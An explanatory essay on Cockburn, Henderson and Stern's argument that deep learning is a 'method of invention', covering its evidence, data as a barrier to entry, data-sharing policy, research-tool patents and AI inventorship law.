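# Iain Cockburn on innovation and competition policy when AI is a research tool

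## Why Cockburn and his co-authors see AI as a method of invention

Iain Cockburn is an economist at Boston University who works on patents, drug research and technical change. He wrote his doctoral thesis at Harvard under Zvi Griliches, an economist whose work on farm technology supplied this topic's central idea. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) lists papers with Rebecca Henderson on drug discovery going back to 1994. In September 2017 Cockburn, Henderson (of Harvard) and Scott Stern (of MIT) presented a joint paper to the first conference on the economics of artificial intelligence (AI) at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US network of academic economists. The paper was about deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data to predict or generate outcomes. They argued that deep learning may change how people invent things, as well as improving particular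 products, and asked what that would mean for patents, data and competition.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* by Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) appeared as a working paper in March 2018. A book chapter with much the same text and a new subtitle, "An Exploratory Analysis", followed in May 2019 (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019).

### Hybrid corn and lenses

A method of invention is a research tool that changes how new things are found or designed, rather than only improving one product. Cockburn and his co-authors took the phrase from Griliches, who used it for a technique for breeding corn. Alfred North Whitehead had used nearly the same words earlier, in "The Nineteenth Century", a chapter of his 1925 book *Science and the Modern World*. He called "the invention of the method of invention" the greatest invention of that century, and he meant something much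 broader than Griliches did, the disciplined, professional way of getting from scientific ideas to finished products.

The breeder first self-pollinates corn for four or more years, keeping only the best plants. The resulting inbred lines are feeble, but crossing two unrelated lines restores the vigor, and some of the crosses outperform ordinary corn. For a decade this had little commercial use, because the crossed seed had to grow on the feeble inbred plants, which made it scarce, awkwardly sized and expensive. In 1918 Donald Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station suggested crossing two of the crosses, which solved the problem. In *Hybrid Corn*, his doctoral dissertation, Griliches (1957) argued that the result was "an invention of a method of inventing" rather than a single new variety, and that breeders had to repeat the work for each area.

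So the benefits arrived unevenly. In Iowa, hybrids went from 6 percent of corn acreage in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940, while good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s, about a decade after the Corn Belt had them. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, attributed much of the delay to profit. Seed producers went first to the places where they could sell the most seed, and most southern experiment stations contributed little until late. The method had been available to everyone since 1918, but hybrids suited to a region were developed only once someone found the work worth paying for.

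Griliches's dissertation contains two other details that bear on policy, though Cockburn and his co-authors do not use them. From 1925, the US Department of Agriculture and the Corn Belt experiment stations ran a joint program in which they exchanged information and breeding material very freely. Many new firms also entered the market. In one Iowa district, the number of producers that submitted hybrids to the yield test rose from 5 in 1935 to 50 in 1941. Griliches did not test whether the sharing caused the entry, but in this case a method of invention, a shared stock of research material and a crowded market occurred together.

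Lenses are the chapter's other historical example. In spectacles they were a useful product, but in microscopes and telescopes they let people see things nobody had seen and opened new fields of inquiry. Cockburn and colleagues use this contrast to define a method of invention fairly narrowly, as a tool that changes which problems researchers can take on and how they approach them. Many research tools don't qualify because they only make existing research cheaper or better.

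### Tools that work in many fields

The other half of the argument concerns breadth. A general purpose technology is used in many sectors, keeps improving, and leads to further innovation in them. The electric motor, the standard example, reorganized factories, farms, shops and house building.

In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg explained why such technologies tend to attract too little investment. Suppose hospitals find a valuable new use for a core technology. Their demand gives the technology's makers a reason to improve it, and the improvement then helps banks and farms, which paid nothing toward the hospitals' work. Hospitals ignore those gains when they set their budgets, as does every other sector, so the whole system innovates less than it could.

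Breadth and method are separate properties, and Cockburn and colleagues cross them in a two-by-two table:

| | Not a general purpose technology | General purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as autonomous vehicles |
| **Method of invention** | Fixed-program research software, such as the algorithms behind fMRI brain scans | Deep learning |

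The fMRI software transformed the study of the brain but has no obvious use in aerospace. The OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for medical research, is similarly specialized. Some of the classifications are tentative. Cockburn and his co-authors say only that robotics "may well" turn out to be a general purpose technology, and that deep learning has the potential to be both a general purpose technology and a method of invention.

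The bottom right-hand cell should concern governments because inventors of research tools are harder to reward than inventors of ordinary products. With an ordinary product, the inventor sells to the people who benefit, and a patent holds off imitators for long enough to pay for the work. Much of a research tool's value comes later, from products that other people develop and that nobody can list in advance. Cockburn and his co-authors draw on the economist Suzanne Scotchmer to explain the problem. If toolmakers have weak rights, they may never build the tool. If they have strong rights and cannot agree good contracts with users beforehand, there is a risk of hold-up, in which a company builds a research program around the tool and the owner then demands a high price, knowing that the company cannot get its money back. Deep learning, if it belongs in that cell, combines this problem with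 the underinvestment that affects general purpose technologies. Cockburn and his co-authors describe the dynamics of such technologies as poorly understood, which is a reason for caution about any policy based on them.

### What the counts of papers and patents test

To see whether deep learning was spreading, Cockburn and his colleagues collected 95,840 scientific publications from 1990 to 2015 and 13,615 US patents from 1990 to 2014. They sorted these into learning, robotics and symbolic systems (the older approach of programming explicit logical rules). They classified the publications by keyword, and the patents by keywords in their titles and by the patent office's classes. Learning accounted for 61 percent of the publications, robotics for about 22 percent and symbolic systems for 12.5 percent.

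The main finding is a shift after 2009 toward papers on learning in journals outside computer science. Over seven years, the number of these papers more than doubled, and they came to make up just under half of all AI publications. (The 2015 figure is an estimate, scaled up from nine months of data.) Between 2004–2006 and 2013–2015, learning papers rose from 258 to 600 in biology, from 231 to 516 in medicine and from 271 to 970 in neuroscience, but by only 18 percent in computer science.

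The pattern is real but less clear-cut than the totals suggest. In physics, robotics added more papers than learning did, 70 against 45, possibly because the robotics keywords include "sensor networks". They also include "computer vision", where deep learning had its most famous early success. The learning keywords include "decision-making", a term that many papers use without involving neural networks. Cockburn and his co-authors therefore counted a broad family of learning methods that includes deep learning.

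The patent data support the thesis less strongly. Robotics still had more patents than learning, 5,524 to 3,832, and 77 percent of all AI patents were in computing. Cockburn and his co-authors saw learning patents accelerate at the very end of the period and expected more to follow.

This evidence tests only whether learning methods were spreading across fields, and in publications they were. That supports the general purpose half of the hypothesis, and Cockburn and his co-authors accordingly claim evidence for "at least one" of their hypotheses. A count of papers cannot show that the researchers who wrote them discovered more per dollar or per year, as they should with a new method of invention. It also doesn't measure whether firms with more data beat firms with less, or compare policies.

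### From hypothesis to policy

The policy claims rest on the theory and are all conditional. Firms may race to gather data and then use it to keep competitors out, so rules on access to data would be partly competition policy. Researchers and companies have too little incentive to pool data, and would need rules for assigning credit that reward them for doing so. Patent offices may struggle with deep learning as they did with gene fragments, and legal concepts such as "inventor" may not fit it well. Research spending may also shift from skilled labor to prediction from large datasets.

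Cockburn and his co-authors state their views more firmly in the abstract of the working paper than in the conclusion of the chapter. In the abstract, they suggest that policies to encourage "transparency and sharing of core datasets" may be critical for research productivity and competition, and they report "strong evidence" of a shift toward applied learning research. In the conclusion, they write that their purpose was not to offer "clear guidance for policy", and they describe their analysis as preliminary and consistent with their hypothesis. The two passages do not quite contradict each other, since the policy suggestion is qualified with "may". But bibliometric data cannot support that suggestion, so the conclusion is the better guide to what they established.

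### What has aged since 2017

Cockburn and colleagues said the deep learning of their day was good at fairly narrow problems, such as recognizing faces or playing Go, and needed a lot of human planning. AI is no longer so limited. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) describe systems that produce text, computer code, chemical structures and mathematical proofs, as well as research agents that propose questions, run experiments and write up the results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats which human, if any, conceived an invention as a practical question.

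Cockburn and his co-authors also thought symbolic systems had stalled, and they classified "natural language processing" as symbolic. Modern language models use deep learning, so rerunning the 2017 keyword search would classify some of the most important learning papers of recent years as symbolic, or exclude them for mixing fields.

Other premises were about markets. In 2017 there were few organized markets for trained models, but some companies now sell access by subscription and others release models for anyone to download. The authors also assumed that the algorithms were public and that data was the input firms could keep to themselves. Leading developers have since become more secretive about their models too. Baily and colleagues, for example, left OpenAI's GPT-4 out of a chart of model sizes because its size is not known. These changes cast doubt on the policy reasoning, which relied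 heavily on data being the scarce input. They don't weaken the central hypothesis, because a tool with wider reach fits the bottom right-hand cell better than before.

Baily and colleagues, who work at the Brookings Institution and the US Federal Reserve Board, apply the same two categories to generative AI. They contrast these with a third category, technologies like the light bulb, which made workers more productive but stopped adding to growth once every workplace had one. A general purpose technology keeps growth going for longer by prompting further innovations, and a method of invention does so by lowering the cost of research. They conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both.

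Baily and colleagues' evidence on research mostly shows that researchers use AI. Workers in the life, physical and social sciences made up 0.9 percent of US employment but accounted for an estimated 6.4 percent of prompts to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. On earnings calls from 2023 onward, about 60 public companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research. This evidence is more relevant than a count of papers, but it does not show that research became more productive. Early versions of the study cited a paper that seemed to show such a gain in materials science. After the author's institution questioned the work, Baily and colleagues withdrew the citation and noted that credible evidence on research efficiency would be timely.

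They also define a method of invention more loosely, as anything that makes research and development more efficient, and their examples include the personal computer and the internet protocol. A language model that drafts grant applications well could meet that definition, but it would not meet the stricter one in the 2019 chapter, which requires a new approach to innovation and not just a cheaper version of the old one.

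Cockburn later studied how knowledge of AI spreads geographically. Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen (2024), in *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?*, divided the United States into local labor markets and identified as hotspots those that had produced many AI papers and patents before 2007. They then tracked growth in demand for AI skills using online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019. Being 200 km farther from the nearest hotspot was associated with lower growth in AI jobs' share of vacancies, by an amount equal to 17 percent of the median area's growth over seven years. The effect was driven by distance from places that produced papers, with distance from places that produced patents mattering much less.

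This result suggests that openness alone does not ensure access. People can read a published paper anywhere, yet AI hiring grew more slowly in places farther from its authors. Travel times and time zones did not explain the pattern. State borders explained about a fifth of it, perhaps because Americans are reluctant to move to another state and unwritten know-how moves with people. Hunt and colleagues measured hiring, not invention. Their job advertisements end in July 2019, before capable general models were available through chat, so distance may matter less now.

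## Does control of data protect leading firms?

Cockburn and his co-authors based their competition argument on the assumption that algorithms were public but data could be private. A rival without the data could therefore make worse predictions than the data's owner, even with the same software and equally good engineers.

### From an early lead to a barrier to entry

A firm that enters a market early can use data on its customers and its technology to improve its models' predictions. Better predictions can attract more users, who generate more data. Cockburn and colleagues thought such a firm could raise a barrier to entry, a cost that new firms face and established firms do not, and dominate its market "over at least the medium term". The firm could be a start-up as easily as an incumbent, and it would need neither patents nor the usual network effects, in which people join a service because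 others already use it.

Firms that expect control of data to protect them from competitors will race to collect it. If five companies were developing self-driving cars, each would record millions of miles of ordinary road, mostly duplicating the others' work. Each would also record a few rare accidents that nobody else has and keep its recordings to itself, so all five models would be worse than one trained on everything. Cockburn and his co-authors suggested that this splitting of data might matter even more than the barrier to entry, because it would also slow the improvement of deep learning for every other sector that uses it.

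Cockburn and his coauthors argued that an early entrant may gain a lasting advantage if there are increasing returns to having more of the same data (scale) or more kinds of data (scope). Their argument depends on those returns, which they did not measure. They also wrote that where data and algorithms are free, deep learning could lower barriers to entry by letting a newcomer rent computing power instead of hiring a large team of specialists.

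They proposed rules to ensure access to data as a remedy, but only sketched them. They asked whether records of a person's shopping and travel should belong to that person or to the company that collected them, and whether consumers might collectively want such records, suitably anonymized, in the public domain. They did not say which firms would have to share data, which data, or at what price.

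### How much does more data help?

The benefit of more data depends on how quickly a model's error falls as data is added. Suppose, for illustration, that the error is proportional to n^(-b), where n is the number of training examples and a larger b means the error falls faster. Ten times the data then multiplies the error by 10^(-b), a cut of 44 percent when b = 0.25 and 21 percent when b = 0.1.

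Returns diminish in both cases. With b = 0.25 and an error of 10 percent after the first million examples, the next 9 million cut the error by 4.4 percentage points, and the 90 million after that cut it by only 2.5. Economists would not call these increasing returns. But Cockburn and colleagues explained their condition loosely, saying there is "more learning to be had from the larger data set", and any curve with b above zero fits that description.

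Diminishing returns weaken the barrier because a smaller rival's disadvantage in accuracy is less than its disadvantage in data. An entrant with a tenth of the leader's data has an error 78 percent higher when b = 0.25, and only 26 percent higher when b = 0.1. If users care more about price or design than about that gap, the entrant wins some of them and starts to catch up. Suppose the leader has 10 million examples, the entrant has 1 million, and users supply another 20 million over the following year. If the firms split the users evenly, they finish with 20 million and 11 million, and with b = 0.25 the entrant's error is only 16 percent higher. If every user picks the better predictor, the leader finishes with 30 million, the entrant still has 1 million, and the entrant's error is more than twice the leader's. A data lead can therefore last despite diminishing returns if the most accurate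 firm takes the market.

Real learning curves vary. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied Amazon's weekly sales forecasts using the company's own data. Theory suggested that errors would shrink with the square root of the amount of data (b = 0.5), so ten times the data would cut them by 68 percent. Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew, with diminishing returns. Adding products to a category made almost no difference, with a few exceptions. A bigger catalog alone therefore gave Amazon little forecasting advantage, though the study did not compare Amazon with a competitor.

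Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) found larger benefits in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, a study of Chinese facial recognition companies that win contracts from public security agencies. Companies with contracts from agencies that had a lot of surveillance video later developed substantially more commercial software than companies whose contracts came with little data. Data gathered for policing thus helped companies make products for other customers, which is the kind of return to scope the theory depends on. The study shows that access to data affects what firms produce, but not that firms without such contracts had to leave the market.

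### Many entrants and scattered patents

The 2019 chapter contains signs that no barrier had yet formed. Cockburn and his co-authors saw plenty of entry in most areas where firms were applying AI. They thought that probably more than twenty firms were doing serious research on autonomous vehicles, and that none had a decisive lead. This did not reassure them, since firms may crowd into a market because they expect the winner to have great power later. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, since it would then be consistent with either many entrants or few.

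They also calculated how concentrated the ownership of AI patents was in each sector, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The index is the sum of squared percentage shares, and it ranges from near 0, for many small holders, to 10,000, for a single holder. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same figure. The patent counts below are estimated from the sector shares in the chapter.

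| Sector | AI patents, 1990–2014 | Index | Equivalent number of equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 1,000 | 78 | 129 |
| Hardware and software | 9,700 | 87 | 115 |
| Electronics | 1,000 | 115 | 87 |
| Other | 400 | 129 | 77 |
| Communications | 600 | 141 | 71 |
| Chemicals | 100 | 153 | 65 |
| Automotive | 300 | 197 | 51 |
| Business software | 100 | 222 | 45 |
| Medical | 270 | 291 | 34 |
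| Computer peripherals | 50 | 296 | 34 |
| Data and storage | 110 | 367 | 27 |

All of these figures are very low. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its index exceeds 1,800. Some of the variation comes from small numbers of patents. With only 50 patents, the index for peripherals could not fall below 200 even if a different firm owned each one.

Patent shares cannot show whether control of data protects leading firms. The theory is about firms that keep their data private, and patent records do not include those datasets. Many of the patents cover robotics rather than learning, and patent classes are not markets in which firms compete. The series also ends in 2014. At most, the table shows that no small group of firms had used patents to keep others out of AI by then.

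### Sharing data and the reason to collect it

Matthew Mitchell, an economist at the University of Toronto, discussed the chapter in *Comment on "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation"* (2019), published in the same volume. He compared AI to a hammer that needs nails to be useful and also produces them. Google's search engine initially drew users because it was better, and their searches then gave Google data that strengthened its position.

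The comparison supports the feedback argument but complicates the remedy. If a firm must share its data, its rivals can use their own AI tools more productively. But the data are then worth less to the firm that generated them, so it has less reason to use its own tools. Economists often handle this trade-off by separating competition before an invention, which encourages firms to innovate, from competition after it, which reduces their reward. Mitchell pointed out that this distinction breaks down when each innovation generates the data for the next, because competition after one innovation is also competition before another.

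People may object on privacy grounds to a rule that passes their records to several companies, but a rule that leaves the records with one company also keeps them from its competitors. Mitchell expected privacy concerns to reduce competition in AI, and advised governments to pay the closest attention to young fields that few firms have entered.

Search has since become a practical test of such a rule. The US government sued Google in 2020, and in 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its search index data and some data on how users interact with results, but no advertising data. The order is narrower than a general access rule because it covers one firm and follows a finding of illegal conduct. Google had also paid Apple and others to make its search engine the default, so the case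 does not show that data alone would have kept rivals out.

Both sides have appealed. In July, antitrust enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding, MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October. The two sides jointly requested a hearing as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has told the trial court that the enforcers' proposed measures go further than the court intended in its order.

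In early December 2026, six years after the government sued, the rule's future is still uncertain. This is a problem because the advantage the rule is meant to counter is supposed to grow with time. A search start-up can hardly plan around Google's data when a court may soon cancel its right to the data.

### Is data the scarce input in generative AI?

In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), Alden Abbott and Satya Marar of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, reject the idea that control of data protects leading firms in generative AI. They point out that developers can scrape the web, download open datasets, buy data from brokers or license copyrighted work. OpenAI's ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot although Google and Meta had far more user data. By November 2024, seventeen laboratories had produced models better than the original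 GPT-4, which had been well ahead of its competitors a year earlier.

Abbott and Marar also use a stricter definition, under which a cost is a barrier to entry only if consumers would be better off if the government acted to remove it. By that standard, high cost alone does not make a dataset a barrier, any more than it makes a factory one, and forced sharing could do harm by discouraging firms from building the platforms that produce the data.

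The record of entry is good evidence that large stores of user data did not determine which firms succeeded in the first years of generative AI, but weaker evidence that the market is competitive. Abbott and Marar cite chatbot shares for December 2025 of 61.3 percent for ChatGPT, 14.6 percent for Google's Gemini and 12.6 percent for Microsoft's Copilot. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 4,100, more than twice the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The leader had some advantage, though it may have been only an early start and a famous name.

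Abbott and Marar write that for specialized models, the right data matter more than the amount, and that a face recognition system for a large city learns more from 100,000 varied faces than from a million faces of one sex or race. This argument may support Cockburn and colleagues, because general text is easy to find, but the right data for reading cell samples or predicting machine failures may belong to one company. Cockburn and colleagues were concerned with specific applications like these. Abbott and Marar also accept that user data improve Google's search results. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Abbott and Marar's is mostly about general models and Cockburn and colleagues' is about particular markets.

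A third view still predicts concentration but gives a broader cause. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) argue that secrecy and patents will not keep competitors out of generative AI for long, and that established firms will instead rely on complementary assets, meaning what a company needs, besides the idea behind a model, to profit from it. They list six: computing power, the capacity to serve a model to users, safety procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and the data that users generate. Because two of the six are types of data, this view extends the 2019 argument more than it contradicts it.

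Azoulay and colleagues expect start-ups to survive mainly by building applications on top of the large firms' models, much as app developers depend on Apple and Google. If they are right, a rule on data access would be too narrow, because a newcomer with every dataset it wanted would still have to rent computing power from its competitors. They suggest that governments break up control of these assets or help firms share them, but expect strong political opposition. They think the best hope may be a "rogue" technology giant that releases its models openly to weaken its rivals, and name Meta as a candidate.

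A mathematical result from September 2026 fits the view that computing power can matter more than private data. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, produced by an internal system and written in Lean, a proof-checking language. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026), about 10,000 of the company's AI agents reached the result in 88 hours. Mathematics depends mostly on published work, and OpenAI's visible advantages were an unreleased model and enough computing power to run thousands of copies of it.

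Those advantages did not prevent everyone else from making progress. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, relying heavily on Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and had their own breakthrough in August. Alpöge works for Anthropic, so they were not complete outsiders, but most of what they used was for sale.

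### When the supplier is also a rival

Buckmaster had put drafts of the whole project into Codex, and he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on them. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but Buckmaster says, in an account quoted by Willison, that it did not answer a second question about training. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI has since denied seeing the work and says Buckmaster's prompts over the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

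Cockburn and his co-authors worried about firms that keep their own data from competitors. They did not raise the problem here, which is that a company sells a research tool, does research itself, and may hold its customers' unpublished work on its servers.

A second dispute began the same month, in biology. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic credited Claude with a discovery made with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for unusual relatives of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They narrowed more than 200,000 of these enzymes to 3,500 candidate systems and then to 20 written reports. One report described a family of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a long array of repeated DNA that resembles part of the CRISPR system used in gene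 editing. The new system's function is not yet known. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, cite session transcripts in which Claude noticed the repeats by reading the sequences directly.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He does not allege that Anthropic took the work deliberately. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than the company's account suggests. Anthropic did not respond to CNN. It had said in September that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team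 cannot read them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Neither case establishes that a supplier used a customer's work. Researchers often make similar discoveries at about the same time, and other specialists could see that the problems both teams were working on were promising. But customers cannot easily check a supplier's assurances, and the doubt alone could change how they behave. A laboratory that fears losing credit may keep its best ideas out of the tool and lose much of the tool's benefit, or it may pay for a model that it can run on its own machines.

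Competition authorities have met a similar conflict in online shopping. In 2022 the European Commission accepted a commitment from Amazon to stop using non-public data about independent sellers in its own retail business. An equivalent rule for AI suppliers would restrict the flow of data, whereas Cockburn and his co-authors wanted to widen it. The rule would stop a supplier's research staff, and the models they use, from learning from customers' unpublished work. It would need outside audits, because customers cannot inspect the supplier's training data themselves.

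## Patents, databases and open access to research tools

If a supplier of AI tools is not allowed to learn from its customers' work, it has to earn its money from fees. Scotchmer, whose work Cockburn and his co-authors draw on, explained in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (1991) why such fees are hard to set.

Suppose a research tool costs 10 to create and makes two products possible, each developed by a different company. Each product is worth 8 and costs 2 to develop, so each company gains 6 before it pays for the tool. The combined gain of 12 exceeds the tool's cost, so the tool is worth building. But if the toolmaker has no rights, both companies use the tool for free and the toolmaker loses 10. If they agree beforehand on a fee of 5.5 per product, the toolmaker collects 11 and earns 1, and each company earns 0.5. Any fee between 5 and 6 would leave all three with a gain.

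Now suppose the toolmaker sets its price only after the companies have spent their 2. Each has a finished product worth 8 that it cannot legally sell without a license, so it would pay up to 8 for one. A company that pays 8 loses 2 overall. Companies that foresee this hold-up never start, and the toolmaker earns nothing. If each company instead splits the 8 evenly with the toolmaker, the company comes out 2 ahead, but the toolmaker collects only 4 from each, or 8 in total, and cannot cover its costs.

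Contracts signed before research begins are hard to write for a tool with many uses. DuPont, which controlled the rights to the OncoMouse, wanted a share of sales from discoveries that academic users made with it. The company eased those terms in 1999, after negotiations with the US National Institutes of Health. Subscriptions to AI models avoid part of the problem, since a laboratory sees the price before it starts work. The supplier can still raise the price or withdraw the model once the laboratory depends on it, unless a competitor offers something similar.

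### Gene fragments and software

Cockburn and his co-authors base their warning about patent offices on the case of expressed sequence tags, short stretches of DNA that identify a gene without revealing what it does. In 1991 the National Institutes of Health applied for patents on hundreds of them, and companies later filed for many thousands more. Cockburn and his co-authors argue that patent offices lacked the capacity to cope and that courts issued conflicting decisions. They write that the resulting uncertainty delayed new patents and reduced research productivity and competition.

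The uncertainty lasted a long time. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) tightened its rules on usefulness in 2001, and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, did not reject a Monsanto application for five fragments of maize DNA until 2005. But Cockburn and his co-authors cite no measurement of the damage to research or competition, so the episode is a reason to worry about AI patents but doesn't show how much harm similar uncertainty would do.

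Cockburn had written about this subject before, in a 2004 chapter on the economics of genome patents and a 2005 chapter on intellectual property in bioinformatics. In *Entry and Patenting in the Software Industry* (2011), he and the economist Megan MacGarvie measured how patents affected entry into markets for 27 kinds of software product from 1990 to 2004. A 10 percent increase in the number of patents relevant to a market reduced the rate of entry by 3 to 8 percent. But firms with relevant patent applications of their own were more likely to enter.

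This finding changes how to interpret the low concentration of AI patents, because scattered ownership can also keep firms out. An entrant that needs a hundred patents has more licenses to negotiate if they belong to a hundred owners than if they belong to one. The number of patents also matters, and it has grown. Cockburn and his co-authors saw relatively little patenting of deep learning in 2017. In July 2026, Esfandiari (2026) reported in *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* that grants had passed that number worldwide.

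### Freezers, databases and patents

The owner of a research tool can also control it physically, by keeping cells in a freezer or data behind a password. Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern (a co-author of the AI chapter) studied what happens when that control ends. Their *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011) is about biological resource centers, which store and verify living materials such as cell lines and supply them to other researchers.

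Scientists tend to deposit their most promising materials, so simply comparing deposited materials with others would overstate the centers' effect. Furman and Stern therefore used collections that moved to a center well after the original research appeared, for reasons unrelated to their scientific value, such as a loss of funding. They compared citations to the associated articles before and after the move, using similar articles as controls, and found that citations rose by more than half.

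Heidi Williams found a comparable effect for data in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). The company Celera competed with the public Human Genome Project to sequence human genes. Celera sold access to its database under contracts that restricted redistribution and required licenses for commercial use, while the public project released its sequences freely. In 2001 Celera held 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. By the end of 2003 the project had sequenced them all, making them free to use. Williams compared these genes with others that had been public from the start, and tracked research on Celera's genes before and after they became free. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent, and the shortfall persisted after the restrictions ended.

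In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), by contrast, Bhaven Sampat and Williams found in two tests that gene patents had on average no quantitatively important effect on follow-on research, the later research and product development that builds on a discovery. They also found that companies had patented genes that already looked more valuable, which would distort a simple comparison of patented and unpatented genes. Their first test therefore compared genes in successful applications with genes in rejected ones. Their second used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others and that applicants cannot choose their examiner. Cockburn and Stern, with Samuel Kortum, had documented differences among examiners in 2003.

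Disclosure may explain the difference, because a patent's owner has to publish the sequence, which lets other scientists read it and plan around it. Researchers who declined Celera's terms could not see its data at all. Enforcement may also matter. John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed academic biologists for *View from the Bench* (2005) and found that patents rarely delayed their projects, while trouble getting materials from other laboratories was more common.

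A private training dataset is more like Celera's database than a gene patent, so the genetic evidence supports the chapter's case for open data better than the concerns it raises about patents. However, the evidence addresses only half of Scotchmer's problem. Williams measured the harm Celera's restrictions did after the genes had been sequenced, but not whether a company would have sequenced them without the prospect of selling access.

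### Who owns the data?

Celera paid to produce its sequences, but a store or a ride-sharing company collects records of its customers' behavior as a by-product of serving them. Cockburn and his co-authors asked who should own such records but did not answer. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti addressed the question with a mathematical model in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). Many firms can use the same data at once, but a firm that owns data may hoard it for fear that a competitor will use it to replace them. In the model, consumers do better when they own their data, because they can sell it to several firms and hold back what they want to keep private.

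One person's shopping history is worth very little alone, so a company that wants a useful dataset would have to make deals with millions of people. European lawmakers chose a more limited right, which since 2018 has let people in the European Union copy much of the data they have given one company and pass it to another. This helps customers switch companies, but it doesn't build a shared dataset for research.

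Governments have more control over data that they pay for. In the UK Government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025), published that November, ministers committed up to £137 million to AI in science and made several promises about data:

- UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, will aim by 2030 to store and curate all useful data from every experiment at its own facilities, in a form that others can find and reuse.
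- The government will identify and develop valuable new datasets in fields such as materials science and medical research.
- Three to five pilot projects will collect "dark data", such as failed experiments that nobody published.
- A new data repository will sit beside the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol.

The Protein Data Bank, an open archive founded in 1971, is the example to follow for open research data. By 2020 scientists had contributed 172,816 structures, which Google DeepMind used to train AlphaFold. Researchers have little incentive to publish failed experiments, but an AI model trained only on successes is poor at predicting what doesn't work.

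The commitment on private data is much weaker. Ministers say only that they will "seek agreements" with industry over access to companies' negative results, for example in pharmaceuticals, and a company can refuse. The reuse standard also allows owners to set conditions on access, so data can meet it without being open to everyone. The strategy should add to the public stock of data, but it does little to open the private datasets that worried Cockburn and his co-authors.

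### Can an AI be an inventor?

Cockburn and his co-authors raised but did not answer two questions of patent doctrine. US courts have since partly answered one. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler filed patent applications that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be a human being. The Supreme Court declined to review the case, as IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) notes.

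Cases are harder when a person names themselves as inventor but an AI did much of the work. In February 2024 the USPTO told examiners to ask whether the person had contributed significantly to each claim, using a test that courts had designed for disputes between human co-inventors. It withdrew that approach in November 2025. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI as a tool like laboratory equipment and applies the same standard whether or not an inventor used it. The person must have conceived the invention, which means forming "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The patent attorneys Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the change to a new administration, since the underlying case law stayed the same.

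Examiners presume that the people named on an application are its inventors, and IPWatchdog reports that they will not question this unless an AI is listed. Patents on AI-assisted work should therefore be easier to get, but they may be hard to defend because the USPTO's guidance does not bind courts. The law firm Nixon Peabody expects accused infringers to argue that no human conceived the invention, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from mid-November. Judges had not yet ruled on the USPTO's approach. The firm warns that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent.

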